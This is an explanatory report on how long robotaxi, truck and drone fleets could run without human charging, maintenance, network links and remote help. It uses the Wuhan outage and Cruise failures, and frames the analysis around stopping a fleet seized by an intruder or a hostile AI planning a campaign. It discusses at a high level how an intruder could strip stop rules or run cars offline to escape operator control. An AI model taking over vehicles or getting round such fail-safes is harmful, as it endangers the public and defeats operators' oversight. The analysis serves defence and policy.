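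Wireless charging pads also need some upkeep, because metal lying on a pad can heat up while the pad is working. A Tesla patent application published on October 1, 2026, describes a way to detect such objects by measuring how they change the electrical behavior of small coils in the pad, according to Teslarati's *Tesla moves forward on Wireless Charging for vehicles* (2026). Someone still has to remove the objects once they are detected.

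Battery swapping is much further along, mostly in China. Nio, a Chinese carmaker, runs thousands of stations where a machine unbolts the empty battery from under the car and fits a charged one within a few minutes. Nio has claimed up to 408 swaps a day, or 17 an hour, for its third-generation station, which is about the size of a few parking spaces. Chinese operators also swap the batteries of heavy trucks, and Baidu designed its RT6 robotaxi with a removable battery. A fleet of such vehicles could in principle keep running without anyone plugging in a cable. Waymo's Jaguars could not use a swap station because Jaguar did not design their batteries for quick removal.

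Drones are the furthest along in recharging without people. DJI and Skydio sell weatherproof boxes, usually called docks, in which a drone lands, recharges and takes off again with nobody nearby. Police departments and industrial companies already use them. Wing's delivery drones recharge on the pads where they land. People still load many of the parcels and replace worn batteries, but a drone that carried nothing could fly from a working dock many times before its battery needed replacing. The short flights in the table above would then matter less, and the practical limit would be how far a drone can fly from its dock and still return.

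### Why public chargers are a poor substitute

If the depots closed, a robotaxi could still drive to a public fast charger, and some do so already. Waymo opened its San Diego service in September 2026, and drivers there soon complained that its cars were filling up the charging stations. The Los Angeles Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026) quotes one man who waited an hour and was annoyed to find three Waymos at a station with four spots.

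The cars could not yet plug themselves in. Waymo told the newspaper that it posts people at some public stations to do it, and that a human specialist driving or supervising a car might also charge it during a break. Tesla's robotaxis mostly charge at night at the company's public Supercharger stations, where a human operator connects them. Tesla's North American charging chief said in September that this was the case only "for now", according to *Tesla vuole stazioni Supercharger dedicate solo ai robotaxi* (2026). No public Supercharger has wireless charging pads.

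The next obstacle is payment. Most public stations start a session only after the customer has paid by card or app, or after the charger has recognized the car and billed the account linked to it. The charging company's computers enforce this, so controlling the car does not bypass it. A seized Waymo with a valid account might still get power until somebody blocked the account. Tesla, however, owns both the cars and the chargers, about 75,000 connectors worldwide, so an intruder deep enough in its systems might control both.

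Queues would also slow charging. A station with four stalls can serve about four cars an hour at the speed assumed above, so replacing the Toland Street depot would take nine or ten such stations, even if they had no other customers. Drivers who already resent the robotaxis would be unlikely to plug one in once they heard that the fleet had been hijacked, and they could block a stall by leaving their own car in it.

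By early 2026 the charging company EVgo had set aside 120 stalls for autonomous vehicle companies, which lets their cars avoid the queues. These stalls are small depots and have the same weakness as other depots, which is that there are few sites and their addresses are known.

### Diesel trucks and the Colonial Pipeline

Fueling a truck takes minutes, but like charging, it needs a person. An American highway truck usually carries its 240 gallons in two tanks, one on each side, and somebody has to put a nozzle into each. The pump also requires a payment card, and often a driver or vehicle number.

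Human truckers refuel their own trucks, but operators of driverless trucks leave the job to staff at fixed sites. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, sends its trucks between terminals where people inspect and refuel them. Kodiak, another developer, and the truck-stop chain Pilot announced in 2022 that they would develop services for autonomous trucks, including fueling. Robots that can fill a tank are rare, though the Abu Dhabi fuel company ADNOC has tried one at a filling station.

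A driverless truck needs fuel more often than one with a driver because it doesn't have to stop for rest breaks. US rules limit most truckers to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, so at 60 mph full tanks last about two and a half days. A driverless truck that drove 20 hours a day would empty its tanks in about 31 hours. On the 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, it could make six one-way trips before refueling.

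Some companies pay a contractor to refuel their parked trucks overnight from a tanker. The tanker driver expects the cabs to be empty and would have no reason to be suspicious. A company that discovered its trucks had been hijacked would therefore have to cancel these deliveries at once.

A seized fleet would lose people's cooperation before it ran out of fuel. One tanker delivery of 8,000 gallons fills only 33 trucks, so a fleet of 1,000 would need 30 deliveries each time it filled up. But filling stations store fuel in underground tanks, so some would remain after deliveries stopped.

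The clearest recent test was the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021. The system has 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and the New York area, and the company says it carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On May 7, the company found that criminals had locked files on its business computers for ransom, and it shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Worried drivers rushed to fill their tanks while it was closed, and it restarted on May 12. According to GasBuddy, which tracks fuel prices and outages, 71% of stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, were out of gasoline by May 11, and 87% of those in Washington, D.C., were out on May 14, two days after the restart.

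Even with panic buying, it took about four days to empty most of the stations in one city. Motorists did most of the hoarding, so the shortage was mainly of gasoline, and truck stops that sell diesel might well have lasted longer. A truck with full tanks could also leave the affected region. Waiting for the pumps to run dry would therefore be a slow way to stop seized trucks, and it would stop ambulances and fuel tankers too. Refusing to refuel the trucks would be faster, since each one would need a person's help within about a day of continuous driving.

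### Cars that belong to private owners

Owners charge and refuel private cars themselves, at millions of addresses, so there is no depot to close. Many newer models receive software updates over the air, and some can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves.

If an intruder took over such cars and did nothing visible, then for as long as the takeover stayed secret, owners would keep plugging them in at night and taking them for service when a warning light came on. A robotaxi operator would be harder to fool for that long, because its staff monitor the cars all day.

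These cars would also start with fairly full batteries. Americans drive less than 40 miles a day on average, and a typical new electric car can cover 250 miles or more, so a car in a driveway usually has most of its charge. At the power figures used for robotaxis, 50 kWh would last for roughly 7 to 13 hours of city driving. Gasoline cars are less predictable, since some owners fill up at half a tank and others wait for the warning light.

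Once the intruder used the cars openly, their owners would stop looking after them, one by one. Some would find the driveway empty, and others might hear about it on the news and not plug in that evening. An owner on vacation might not notice for a week, but nobody would be recharging that car in the meantime. In practice, a private fleet would get one charge or one tank for open use, and after that strangers would have to recharge or refuel it.

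A car plugged in at home, like one at a depot, would probably ruin its charging port by driving away. The cars with the fullest batteries are often still plugged in.

Privately owned Cybercabs will need people to charge them until Tesla installs its wireless pads. In November 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reported that Tesla had invited selected customers to buy one, with deliveries planned for December. The car accepts only fast direct-current charging and can't use an ordinary home charger, so each owner will have to send it to a Supercharger, where a person has to plug it in.

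## How soon do tires, sensors and other parts need attention?

Even a fleet that could still charge would slowly wear out. A neglected part may physically disable a vehicle, make it drive worse, or only trigger a software rule that stops it. Robotaxi operators publish few service intervals, so many of the figures below rest on general advice for ordinary cars or on assumptions, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

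### Keeping the sensors clean and aligned

Sensors need attention soonest because dirt can block one at any moment. Digital Trends reported that bird droppings sometimes hit the dome over the lidar on a Waymo car's roof, which could suddenly make the car useless. Waymo added small water jets to rinse the dome and a pair of wipers to clear it.

Later cars have more of this equipment. In a post about driving in fog, Waymo (2021) lists water-repellent films, shaped airflow around the sensors, puffs of air and wipers for its fifth-generation cars. Waymo (2026) says the sixth generation's cameras also have built-in cleaning, and that lidar and radar fill in when a camera's view is limited. The new system has fewer than half as many cameras as the old one, so there is less glass to clean, but dirt on any one camera probably blocks more of the car's view.

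Water jets need washer fluid, and a person has to refill it. Waymo doesn't say how much its cars carry or use. If a car holds 4 liters, which is typical of ordinary cars, and each cleaning takes 50 milliliters, a full tank is enough for 80 cleanings. With one cleaning every ten minutes on a muddy day, the fluid would last about 13 hours, roughly as long as the battery. With one an hour in dry weather, it would last more than three days. The car can still drive with an empty tank and use its wipers and air puffs, but dried mud is hard to remove without liquid.

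Washing can't remove dirt inside a sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes microscopic dust that settles on a camera's image chip and leaves permanent dark spots. Salt and humidity can also corrode the seals of a sensor's housing and let in water, which short-circuits the electronics and destroys the sensor. Corrosion normally takes months or years, and then a technician has to replace the part.

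Sensors must also be aimed precisely. A lidar one degree out of line misplaces an object 100 meters away by about 1.75 meters, more than half the width of a narrow city lane. A pothole or a knock in a parking lot could cause such an error. Software can correct small errors by comparing data from different sensors, but it can't straighten a bent mount. *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) lists calibrating sensors and changing tires as work that people will still have to do.

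Software rules often stop a car before dirt or damage disables it. Waymo (2024), a guide for police and firefighters, says the company's I-Pace has backups for critical systems, including sensors, computing, steering and braking. The car can detect changes to itself and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state, without human help. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes a similar rule for tampering. If the car detects that somebody has manipulated its external sensors, it stops safely, or stays stopped, until it can safely proceed. Waymo has since submitted an updated safety plan that also covers its newer vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026).

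Bad weather can also keep the cars from driving. Waymo (2019) says its cars will stop safely and wait if conditions get bad enough, such as in a sudden snowstorm. The 2025 filing also rules out driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

An intruder could remove all of these rules, but the car would then have to drive with whatever its sensors still picked up. Blocking a street or hitting something large takes much less sensing than carrying passengers safely through city traffic, so dirty sensors would make a seized fleet clumsier long before they made it immobile. Nobody seems to have published a test of how long a robotaxi can drive without manual cleaning. A few days in mud or slush and several weeks in dry weather seem plausible.

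### Dirty seats

Interior cleaning is the most frequent job after charging, but it is needed only because the cars carry passengers. Waymo cleans its vehicles regularly and sends them back to a depot if they need extra cleaning between rides. Vomit and feces need constant wiping up, especially on weekend nights, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

Cleaning staff are among the busiest people at a depot, but their work does not affect a car's ability to drive, so withdrawing them would not stop a seized fleet.

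### Tires

Tires are the first major part that every car wears out simply by driving. Their life in days is a simple division:

> days of tire life = miles a tire lasts ÷ miles driven per day

The average Waymo car drives 190 miles a day, and data from earlier in 2026 give nearly the same figure. *Autonomous driving safety*, a post on an investors' forum, cites Waymo's totals of 170 million driverless miles in its December report and 220 million through March 2026. Burleigh puts the fleet at around 3,000 cars in March. The 50-million-mile increase, spread over 90 days and 3,000 cars, is about 185 miles per car per day.

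Mileage for each car would be better, because an average hides the cars driven the most. In California, CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies in its pilot programs to report the miles each vehicle drives during passenger service. But Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, found the public versions of Waymo's reports heavily redacted because of confidentiality claims. They still show monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles, but not how far each car went.

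Tire life is less certain than mileage. JD Power's *EV Owners Uninformed of Faster Tire Wear, Leading to Lower Satisfaction* (2024) reports that tires wear faster on electric cars because the cars are heavier and their motors deliver more torque. A follow-up JD Power study found owners' satisfaction with their tires converging across electric, hybrid and gasoline cars. The tires may have improved, or owners may now expect less of them. Neither finding gives tire life in miles.

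An electric car's tires might last 25,000 miles, or 132 days at 190 miles a day. Hard city use could cut that to 15,000 miles, or 79 days, and gentle driving could stretch it to 40,000 miles, or 211 days. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says people still rotate the tires, which evens out the wear between the front and rear wheels.

A car can keep driving for a while on worn-out tires. Most US states set the minimum tread depth at 2/32 of an inch, and a tire just below that limit still rolls, though it grips badly in the rain and punctures more easily. If the tires in a fleet of 1,000 cars were at evenly spread stages of wear, about 53 cars would fall below the legal limit in the first week without a mechanic. Most of them would probably keep driving for weeks.

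Ordinary punctures from nails or glass would take cars off the road sooner than worn tread would. If each car gets a flat once every 50,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 has about four a day. A human driver can fit a spare or call for help, while a robotaxi can at most drive a few more miles before the tire comes apart. The puncture rate could be half or double this estimate, and people can also puncture tires on purpose.

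### Brakes, suspension and the battery pack

Jaguar's schedule for private I-Pace owners calls for a service roughly every 21,000 miles or two years. An average Waymo car covers that distance in under four months. Missing a service has no immediate effect, because the work is mostly inspecting parts and replacing a few filters and fluids.

Brake pads on electric cars can last more than 100,000 miles, or about 17 months at Waymo's pace, because the cars slow down mainly by running their motors as generators. Waymo's depot staff do replace brakes, but a seized car would be unlikely to need new ones in its first weeks. Worn pads lengthen the stopping distance, but a car can keep driving on them for quite a while if its hijacker doesn't care about stopping safely.

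Shock absorbers often need replacing after roughly 50,000 miles, which an average Waymo car drives in about nine months. Bad suspension makes a car bounce and wears its tires unevenly. On a robotaxi, it also shakes the sensors, which could affect steering and braking decisions.

The main battery loses capacity gradually, which shortens the car's running time per charge but doesn't stop the car. Jaguar guarantees at least 70% of the original capacity for eight years or 100,000 miles, and a Waymo car reaches that mileage in about 17 months. At 70%, the battery would run the car in the worked example for just under 8 hours instead of 11.

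An electric car's small 12-volt battery powers the electronics that turn the car on, so when it fails, the car may not start even if its main battery is full. These batteries typically last several years, but in a large fleet a few will fail every week.

### Who does the work

Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* reports that the Toland Street site services hundreds of cars a day. When its reporter visited one afternoon just before the 2026 Super Bowl, at least 40 people were in the break room. A garage inside handles brakes, fluids, lidars and other sensors, and spare parts for the Jaguars are stored outside. Workers track how long each job takes because cars don't earn money while they are in the lot.

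Besides the low-battery icon, the dome on a Waymo car can show that the car needs troubleshooting. A spokesperson said that before Waymo added these signals, finding the right car was like looking for a needle in a haystack. Because workers respond to the symbols the cars display, hijacked cars would get repairs as well as charging until staff learned of the takeover.

Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contract worker who handled cars at several San Francisco depots for Transdev, one of the contractors at Toland Street. According to Jalopnik's summary, the worker parked and recharged cars, collected their data, fixed technical problems and passed dirty cars to a cleaner. Handlers earn $29 an hour, get a week of training after orientations at three companies, and learn which depot they will work at only two hours before a shift. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers per depot.

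Somebody could replace a handler in about a week, but repairing the high-voltage battery takes much more skill. In Atlanta, mechanics from the car dealership chain AutoNation repair Waymo's Jaguars. Michael Shannon, who has taught high-voltage safety since 2011, left that shop after less than a year. He said in WSB-TV's *Former mechanic claims he lacked safe tools for repairing Waymos* that the technicians had lacked insulated gloves and tools in 2025, and that opening the battery exposes live wires. Waymo said it had investigated and found that every technician had the right equipment. An untrained helper would risk electrocution repairing the battery.

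Other firms do similar work elsewhere. Moove runs the Phoenix fleet and was soon to take on Miami, according to Axios. Flexdrive, a unit of the ride-hailing company Lyft, has been building an 80,000-square-foot depot for Waymo's cars in Nashville. Avis Budget, the car rental group, agreed in 2025 to run the fleet in Dallas. To stop all maintenance quickly, Waymo would have to contact several companies, and each would have to contact its own workers on shift.

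Parts could run short too. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, so its spares come from existing stock, other suppliers and scrapped cars. Waymo designs its own lidar and builds the core components in California, so an intruder couldn't order one from an auto parts store. For a while, though, a depot's mechanics could keep some cars running with parts taken from others.

### Trucks and drones

US rules require truck drivers to be satisfied that their truck is in safe condition before setting off, and to report any defects at the end of the day. Every truck also needs a full inspection once a year. Companies that run driverless trucks have trained staff do the daily checks at their terminals. A truck can still run without these inspections, so the rules help only if an inspector or police officer manages to stop it.

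The fluid that cleans a diesel engine's exhaust would need attention sooner. A truck uses roughly one gallon of it for every 40 gallons of diesel, so a 20-gallon tank lasts about 5,000 miles, or about four days at 60 mph for 20 hours a day. The engine can run without the fluid, with dirtier exhaust, but its software cuts power to make the owner refill the tank. Since 2025, US regulators have been loosening the requirement for these power cuts. An intruder might also be able to remove the limit, because it is set in software.

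Highway trucks are typically due for an oil change every 25,000 to 50,000 miles, or every three to six weeks at that pace. A truck can keep running when an oil change is overdue, but the risk of engine damage grows. If the front tires last 100,000 miles, they would need replacing after almost three months.

Drones tolerate less damage and wear. A four-propeller drone that loses one propeller usually crashes, and a chipped blade shakes the motors and sensors until something else fails. Makers therefore limit flight hours and battery charges. DJI rates the battery of the drone in its Dock 2 for 400 charging cycles and recommends servicing the dock about every six months. A drone that flew 20 times a day would use up those cycles in 20 days. After that, the battery would hold less charge and flights would get shorter.

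### Hours against months

The table applies Waymo's average mileage to a robotaxi that nobody services. For comparison, the first row is the worked example of a car that nobody recharges.

| What runs out or wears out | Rough time | What happens to the car | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 11 hours | stops | worked example |
| Washer fluid | 13 hours to more than 3 days | sensors get dirtier | assumed tank and use |
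| Clean, aligned sensors | days to weeks, or one unlucky moment | drives worse; a software rule may stop it | estimate |
| Tire punctures | about 1 car in 260 each day | stops after a few miles | assumed rate |
| Tire tread | 2.5 to 7 months | grips worse, punctures more easily | assumed tire life |
| Shock absorbers | about 9 months | drives worse | general advice |
| Brake pads | about 17 months or more | takes longer to stop | typical for electric cars |
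| Main battery's capacity | about 17 months to the warranty limit | runs for less time per charge | Jaguar's warranty |

The car in the worked example travels 174 miles on a full battery, which is 0.7% of the life of a 25,000-mile set of tires. Wearing them out would take about 144 full charges. Without charging, almost every car would therefore run out of power before wear made any difference, though a few might have flat tires or blocked sensors.

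If the chargers kept working and only the mechanics left, the fleet would shrink slowly. At the assumed puncture rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would lose about 110 to flat tires in a month. Dirty sensors and failed electronics would disable others, but probably not most of the fleet. Crashes would speed up the losses considerably, because even a moderate collision can break a sensor or bend the suspension, and nobody would be there to repair the damage.

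## What happens when the machines lose their network connection?

A lost network connection can stop robotaxis within minutes, while a fleet without charging stops over many hours and one without mechanics shrinks over months. This happened to at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026, if the Chinese press is right about the cause. Most of those cars probably had plenty of charge left.

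### What the network carries

A robotaxi connects to its operator's servers over the mobile phone network. The servers send it trip orders, road closures, new maps, software updates and answers to its requests for advice. The car sends back its position, its state of charge, any faults and pictures from its cameras. The operator also uses the connection to call cars back to the depot.

A self-driving car's onboard computers interpret the sensor data, plan a path and control the steering and brakes. These tasks have to run in the car because mobile coverage has gaps in places like tunnels and parking garages, and even a good connection adds a delay.

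| Function | Where it happens | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, planning, steering, braking | on board | continues |
| Maps and driving software | stored on board, updated from servers | car keeps the version it has |
| Trip orders | servers | no new trips |
| Advice | remote staff | no answer |
| Monitoring | remote staff | operator can't see the car |
| Orders to return or stop | servers | do not arrive |

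A car can keep running for a while on an old map, but a map fault can shut down a whole service. Baidu suspended its Apollo Go robotaxi service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily.

The last row of the table is a problem for an operator that has lost control of its fleet. Without the link, the operator can't order its cars to stop or replace any software the intruder has changed.

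### What companies program their cars to do

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked developers of driverless vehicles about remote assistance, including their plans for a failed connection. Seven companies replied. In the truck developer Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that a truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for help went unanswered. Aurora also has plans for continuing to operate during network disruptions, which makes sense for trucks on long highways with patchy coverage.

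Waymo told the senator that its cars can keep driving after losing contact with remote staff until they find an appropriate place to pull over. It also said the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests to staff before anyone answers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said its cars can operate fully and pull over without a connection. Nuro programs its vehicles to come to "a safe state" after a total loss of connection. May Mobility kept its fallback plans confidential, and Tesla did not say what its cars do.

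Motional, Hyundai's driverless-car company, wrote in its letter that its cars can still operate safely with degraded communications. The company stops them anyway "out of an abundance of caution" and so that its staff know what the fleet is doing. California also requires companies that test driverless cars to keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator.

A car that pulls over after losing its network connection drives itself to the side of the road, and the same software could have driven it much farther. Any rule that makes a car stop when it loses its connection must also tolerate short interruptions, or cars would stop in every tunnel, but the companies don't publish how long their cars wait.

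These letters describe what the designers intend. In real outages, cars have often stopped in the traffic lane.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2022 and 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since given up robotaxis, lost contact with its cars several times. In July 2022, Wired described internal company documents about two of these failures. On May 18 of that year, Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Its staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders, or use the system for moving stopped cars to the side of the road.

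On June 28, nearly 60 cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing their connection to a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them blocked downtown streets, with some stopped in crosswalks.

The third case had a different cause. On August 11, 2023, one day after California regulators let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a large music festival in Golden Gate Park, several miles away across the city.

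A working mobile network is therefore not enough, because the operator's servers have to work as well. If either fails, the car's software gets no answer.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Wuhan has Apollo Go's largest fleet in China, with more than 1,000 driverless cars (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). Police began to receive reports of stopped cars at 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The cars were stuck in the middle of the road.

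A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters reported. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100 and says they were on main roads, including the second and third ring roads. Some were on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Several drivers could not avoid the stopped cars and hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

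Accounts differ on whether the riders could get out. The officer said the doors could be opened, but some riders were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Spooky writes that some riders could not open the doors. Local media reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

Two riders had quite different experiences with the emergency line:

- One pressed the button several times, and the system hung up on him each time. He then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), and the rescue staff still took a long time to come.
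- Another told Red Star News, whose report FintecDaily quotes, that his car stopped just after a turn. The screen said the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally and he walked away.

An emergency line that can handle one stuck car can easily fail when a hundred cars get stuck at once. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, cites a similar point from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, that stopping may be the right response for a single car, but dozens stopping together create a new danger for the city's traffic.

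Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. On April 2, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause and would publish the results. In July, most of the cars were still parked in remote lots under sunshades.

They returned in early August to three districts away from the busy center. FintecDaily reports that riders in the economic development zone could get a car, while riders in Caidian district waited a long time and often found none available. On August 18, Apollo Go updated its terms of use to list network faults, lost communications, power failures and hacking as known risks that riders accept.

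### What stopped the cars in Wuhan?

Police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause of the stoppage. 凤凰网 reported in July that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. This is a crude form of the minimal risk condition. An unnamed industry source told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that a safety self-check had probably caused the stop. FintecDaily reported on September 5 that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, and no official finding had appeared by then.

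The lost-link explanation is plausible because cars scattered over a large city don't all have mechanical failures or run out of battery at the same time.

The failure seems to have been in Baidu's own servers, or in the connection between them and the cars. Wuhan's mobile network was probably working, because riders phoned the police and customer service from the stranded cars, and at least one emergency call from inside a car went through.

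It is harder to explain why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped. Some cars may have been parked or charging that evening, and others may have stopped where nobody complained. The fault may also have affected only some servers, or only cars that needed something from the servers at that moment. Baidu has the records that would settle this. Without them, the Wuhan incident is good evidence that many robotaxis can stop at once, but somewhat weaker evidence that losing the connection causes them to stop.

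### Would the stop rule hold against an intruder?

If the press account is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped because of a software rule, like the one that kept Waymo's cars off freeways in November 2026. An intruder who controlled the onboard software could remove the rule, and the cars would then keep driving without a connection until their batteries ran out or something blocked them.

What happens depends largely on how far the intruder has got. An intruder that controls only the operator's servers could send the cars false trip orders, but the cars would still run their original driving software, including the stop rule. Cutting the connection would end the intruder's control, and the cars would pull over or stop in the lane.

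If a hijacker has changed the software in the cars, cutting the connection would not stop them. A hijacker who controls the cars only over the network might also be able to change their software, because operators send updates over the same link. This is harder because makers normally sign their updates digitally so that cars reject software from anyone else.

Aurora told Markey that its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an outsider can't drive them by sending commands. That design would do little against someone who replaced the truck's own software.

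The stop rule can therefore help stop a seized fleet, but mostly early on, before the intruder has reached the cars. An operator that suspects a break-in might have to choose between cutting the connection at once and keeping it open to send its own stop command. Neither choice is obviously better if the operator doesn't know what the intruder controls.

A disconnected car that carried its own instructions could still drive to a given address, perhaps at a set time. It would not receive updates about road closures, or a new destination if police had blocked the old one. The cars would also get in each other's way more, since none would have the others' locations. In San Francisco on July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the same jam, even though they had a working operator at the start of the evening.

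Without a network connection, the cars would also lose contact with the hostile AI. An AI capable of planning a campaign against a city would probably run in a data center, because a car's computer is too small for the largest models. The cars would still have the last version of the plan but no way to revise it.

Losing the network connection does little to stop a single attack, which needs no new orders once the cars are on their way. It matters more in a campaign of several days, because by the second morning nearly all the cars would need charging, and none could check over the network which depots were still open.

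### Machines that need a live link

Some machines can't do much without a connection because a person drives them remotely. Vay, a German company, has people at distant desks drive rental cars to customers in Las Vegas. If the connection fails, the car loses its driver. An intruder would then have to install software that can drive, rather than just delete a rule, and the car may not have the sensors or computers for it.

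Delay also limits remote driving. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds to its US support centers and 250 to those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 65 mph travels about 15 meters between sending a picture and receiving the remote driver's command, not counting the driver's reaction time.

Companies that allow remote driving keep it slow. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Senator Markey it had never used it outside training.

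Driving cars remotely also takes much more data than sending orders to cars that drive themselves. An order to drive to an address is smaller than a text message, while live video from several cameras takes a few megabits per second. A thousand remotely driven cars would need several gigabits per second across a city's mobile network. A crowded network could therefore disrupt a remotely driven fleet, while cars that drove themselves could work with an intermittent connection.

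Drones vary in how much they depend on a live link. A person flying a drone by its camera needs one, and jamming has brought down many such drones in the war in Ukraine. But even a cheap consumer drone can usually fly back to its starting point when the signal drops. Wing's delivery drones fly planned routes while one pilot oversees many at once, so they don't need the pilot's link to stay in the air. A software rule also determines what these drones do after losing the link.

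Most drones also rely on satellite positioning, which is separate from the mobile network. It keeps working during a mobile outage, and jamming it would not cut the operator's link to the drone.

### China's mandatory standard

China's draft safety standard for automated driving reached its approval stage on June 16, 2026, a few months after the Wuhan outage. 凤凰网 reports that under the draft, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must respond reasonably using its own systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

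China has since adopted the standard as GB 44721-2026, which it issued on July 30 and which takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). A Level 3 vehicle drives itself but may prompt a human to take over, and a Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its operating area. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 (Yicai Global, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

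TechNode, a site about Chinese technology, reports that the government has published the final text, which covers remote assistance. The lost-link requirement in the approval draft is probably in the final text too, because that draft is the last version before adoption, but TechNode's short summary does not mention it.

The requirement is an improvement for ordinary outages. A car that can leave the traffic lane without help doesn't cause a rear-end collision on an elevated road, and its rider doesn't have to wait two hours for the police. The requirement could also keep streets open for ambulances after an earthquake, when the mobile network may fail.

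Better local software makes a car more useful to an intruder who wants it to work offline, so losing the connection does less to stop a hijacked fleet. How much less depends on what counts as a reasonable response to the loss. A car that drives to the nearest safe spot and waits would still stop within minutes. One that finished its trip, or went on to the depot, would be out of its operator's reach for much longer.

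Letting cars drive without a network connection probably adds little hijacking risk. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can already do this, so the leading fleets have the ability with or without a Chinese rule. The stop rule in Wuhan would have worked only against an intruder who had not yet reached the software in the cars, and a car that pulls over and waits would stop that intruder just as well. Regulators could keep traffic lanes clear and still limit hijacking by requiring a disconnected car to leave the lane and stay parked until its operator reconnects.

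Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since October 30, 2026, require companies to send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes. If 100 cars stopped at once, as in Wuhan, and each needed its own crew, a company would need about 100 crews ready to meet that limit.

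## How many people does a driverless fleet need to keep moving?

Shanghai's 15-minute limit applies to cars that need a visit from a crew. Most stuck robotaxis don't need one, because a remote worker or the car's own software resolves the problem. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

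At that ratio, the 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area would need 28 assistants. On the charging assumptions above, six more people could plug in all the cars. So 34 people at a time could cover both advice and charging. A reporter saw more people than that in the break room of the Toland Street depot one afternoon. The fleet would also need cleaners, mechanics and crews to fetch cars that can't move.

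### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response*, a post on the company's blog, and Waymo's letter to Senator Markey together give a fairly complete account of the routine:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could close either of two lanes, and sends a question to the remote staff.
2. A computer system assigns the question to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
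3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and at a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers. Often this means choosing which lane the cones close, but in harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a certain lane or propose a path for it.
5. The car's software compares the answer with what the sensors show at that moment, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
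6. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

Waymo says the exchange takes seconds on average. In one of its videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is clean. A more senior team, based only in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

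A network delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters for this kind of work, such as answering a question about traffic cones, but the wait for an available assistant can be far longer.

Waymo's own figures imply that its cars get at most about a minute and three quarters of human help on an average trip. The company provided over 400,000 rides a week in February, or about 2,400 an hour, and 70 assistants can work at most 4,200 minutes in an hour. The actual help per trip must be well below that maximum, because the staff take breaks and need some slack for busy periods.

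Tesla gives its remote staff more control over its cars than the other six companies, which told Senator Markey that their staff do not drive the cars. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its staff can drive a car slowly as a last resort, move it a short way forward or back, unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. Tesla says it allows this so that a car in a bad spot doesn't have to wait for an employee or a police officer to come and move it. That reduces the number of people a fleet needs on the street, but only for cars that still have power and a connection.

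### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

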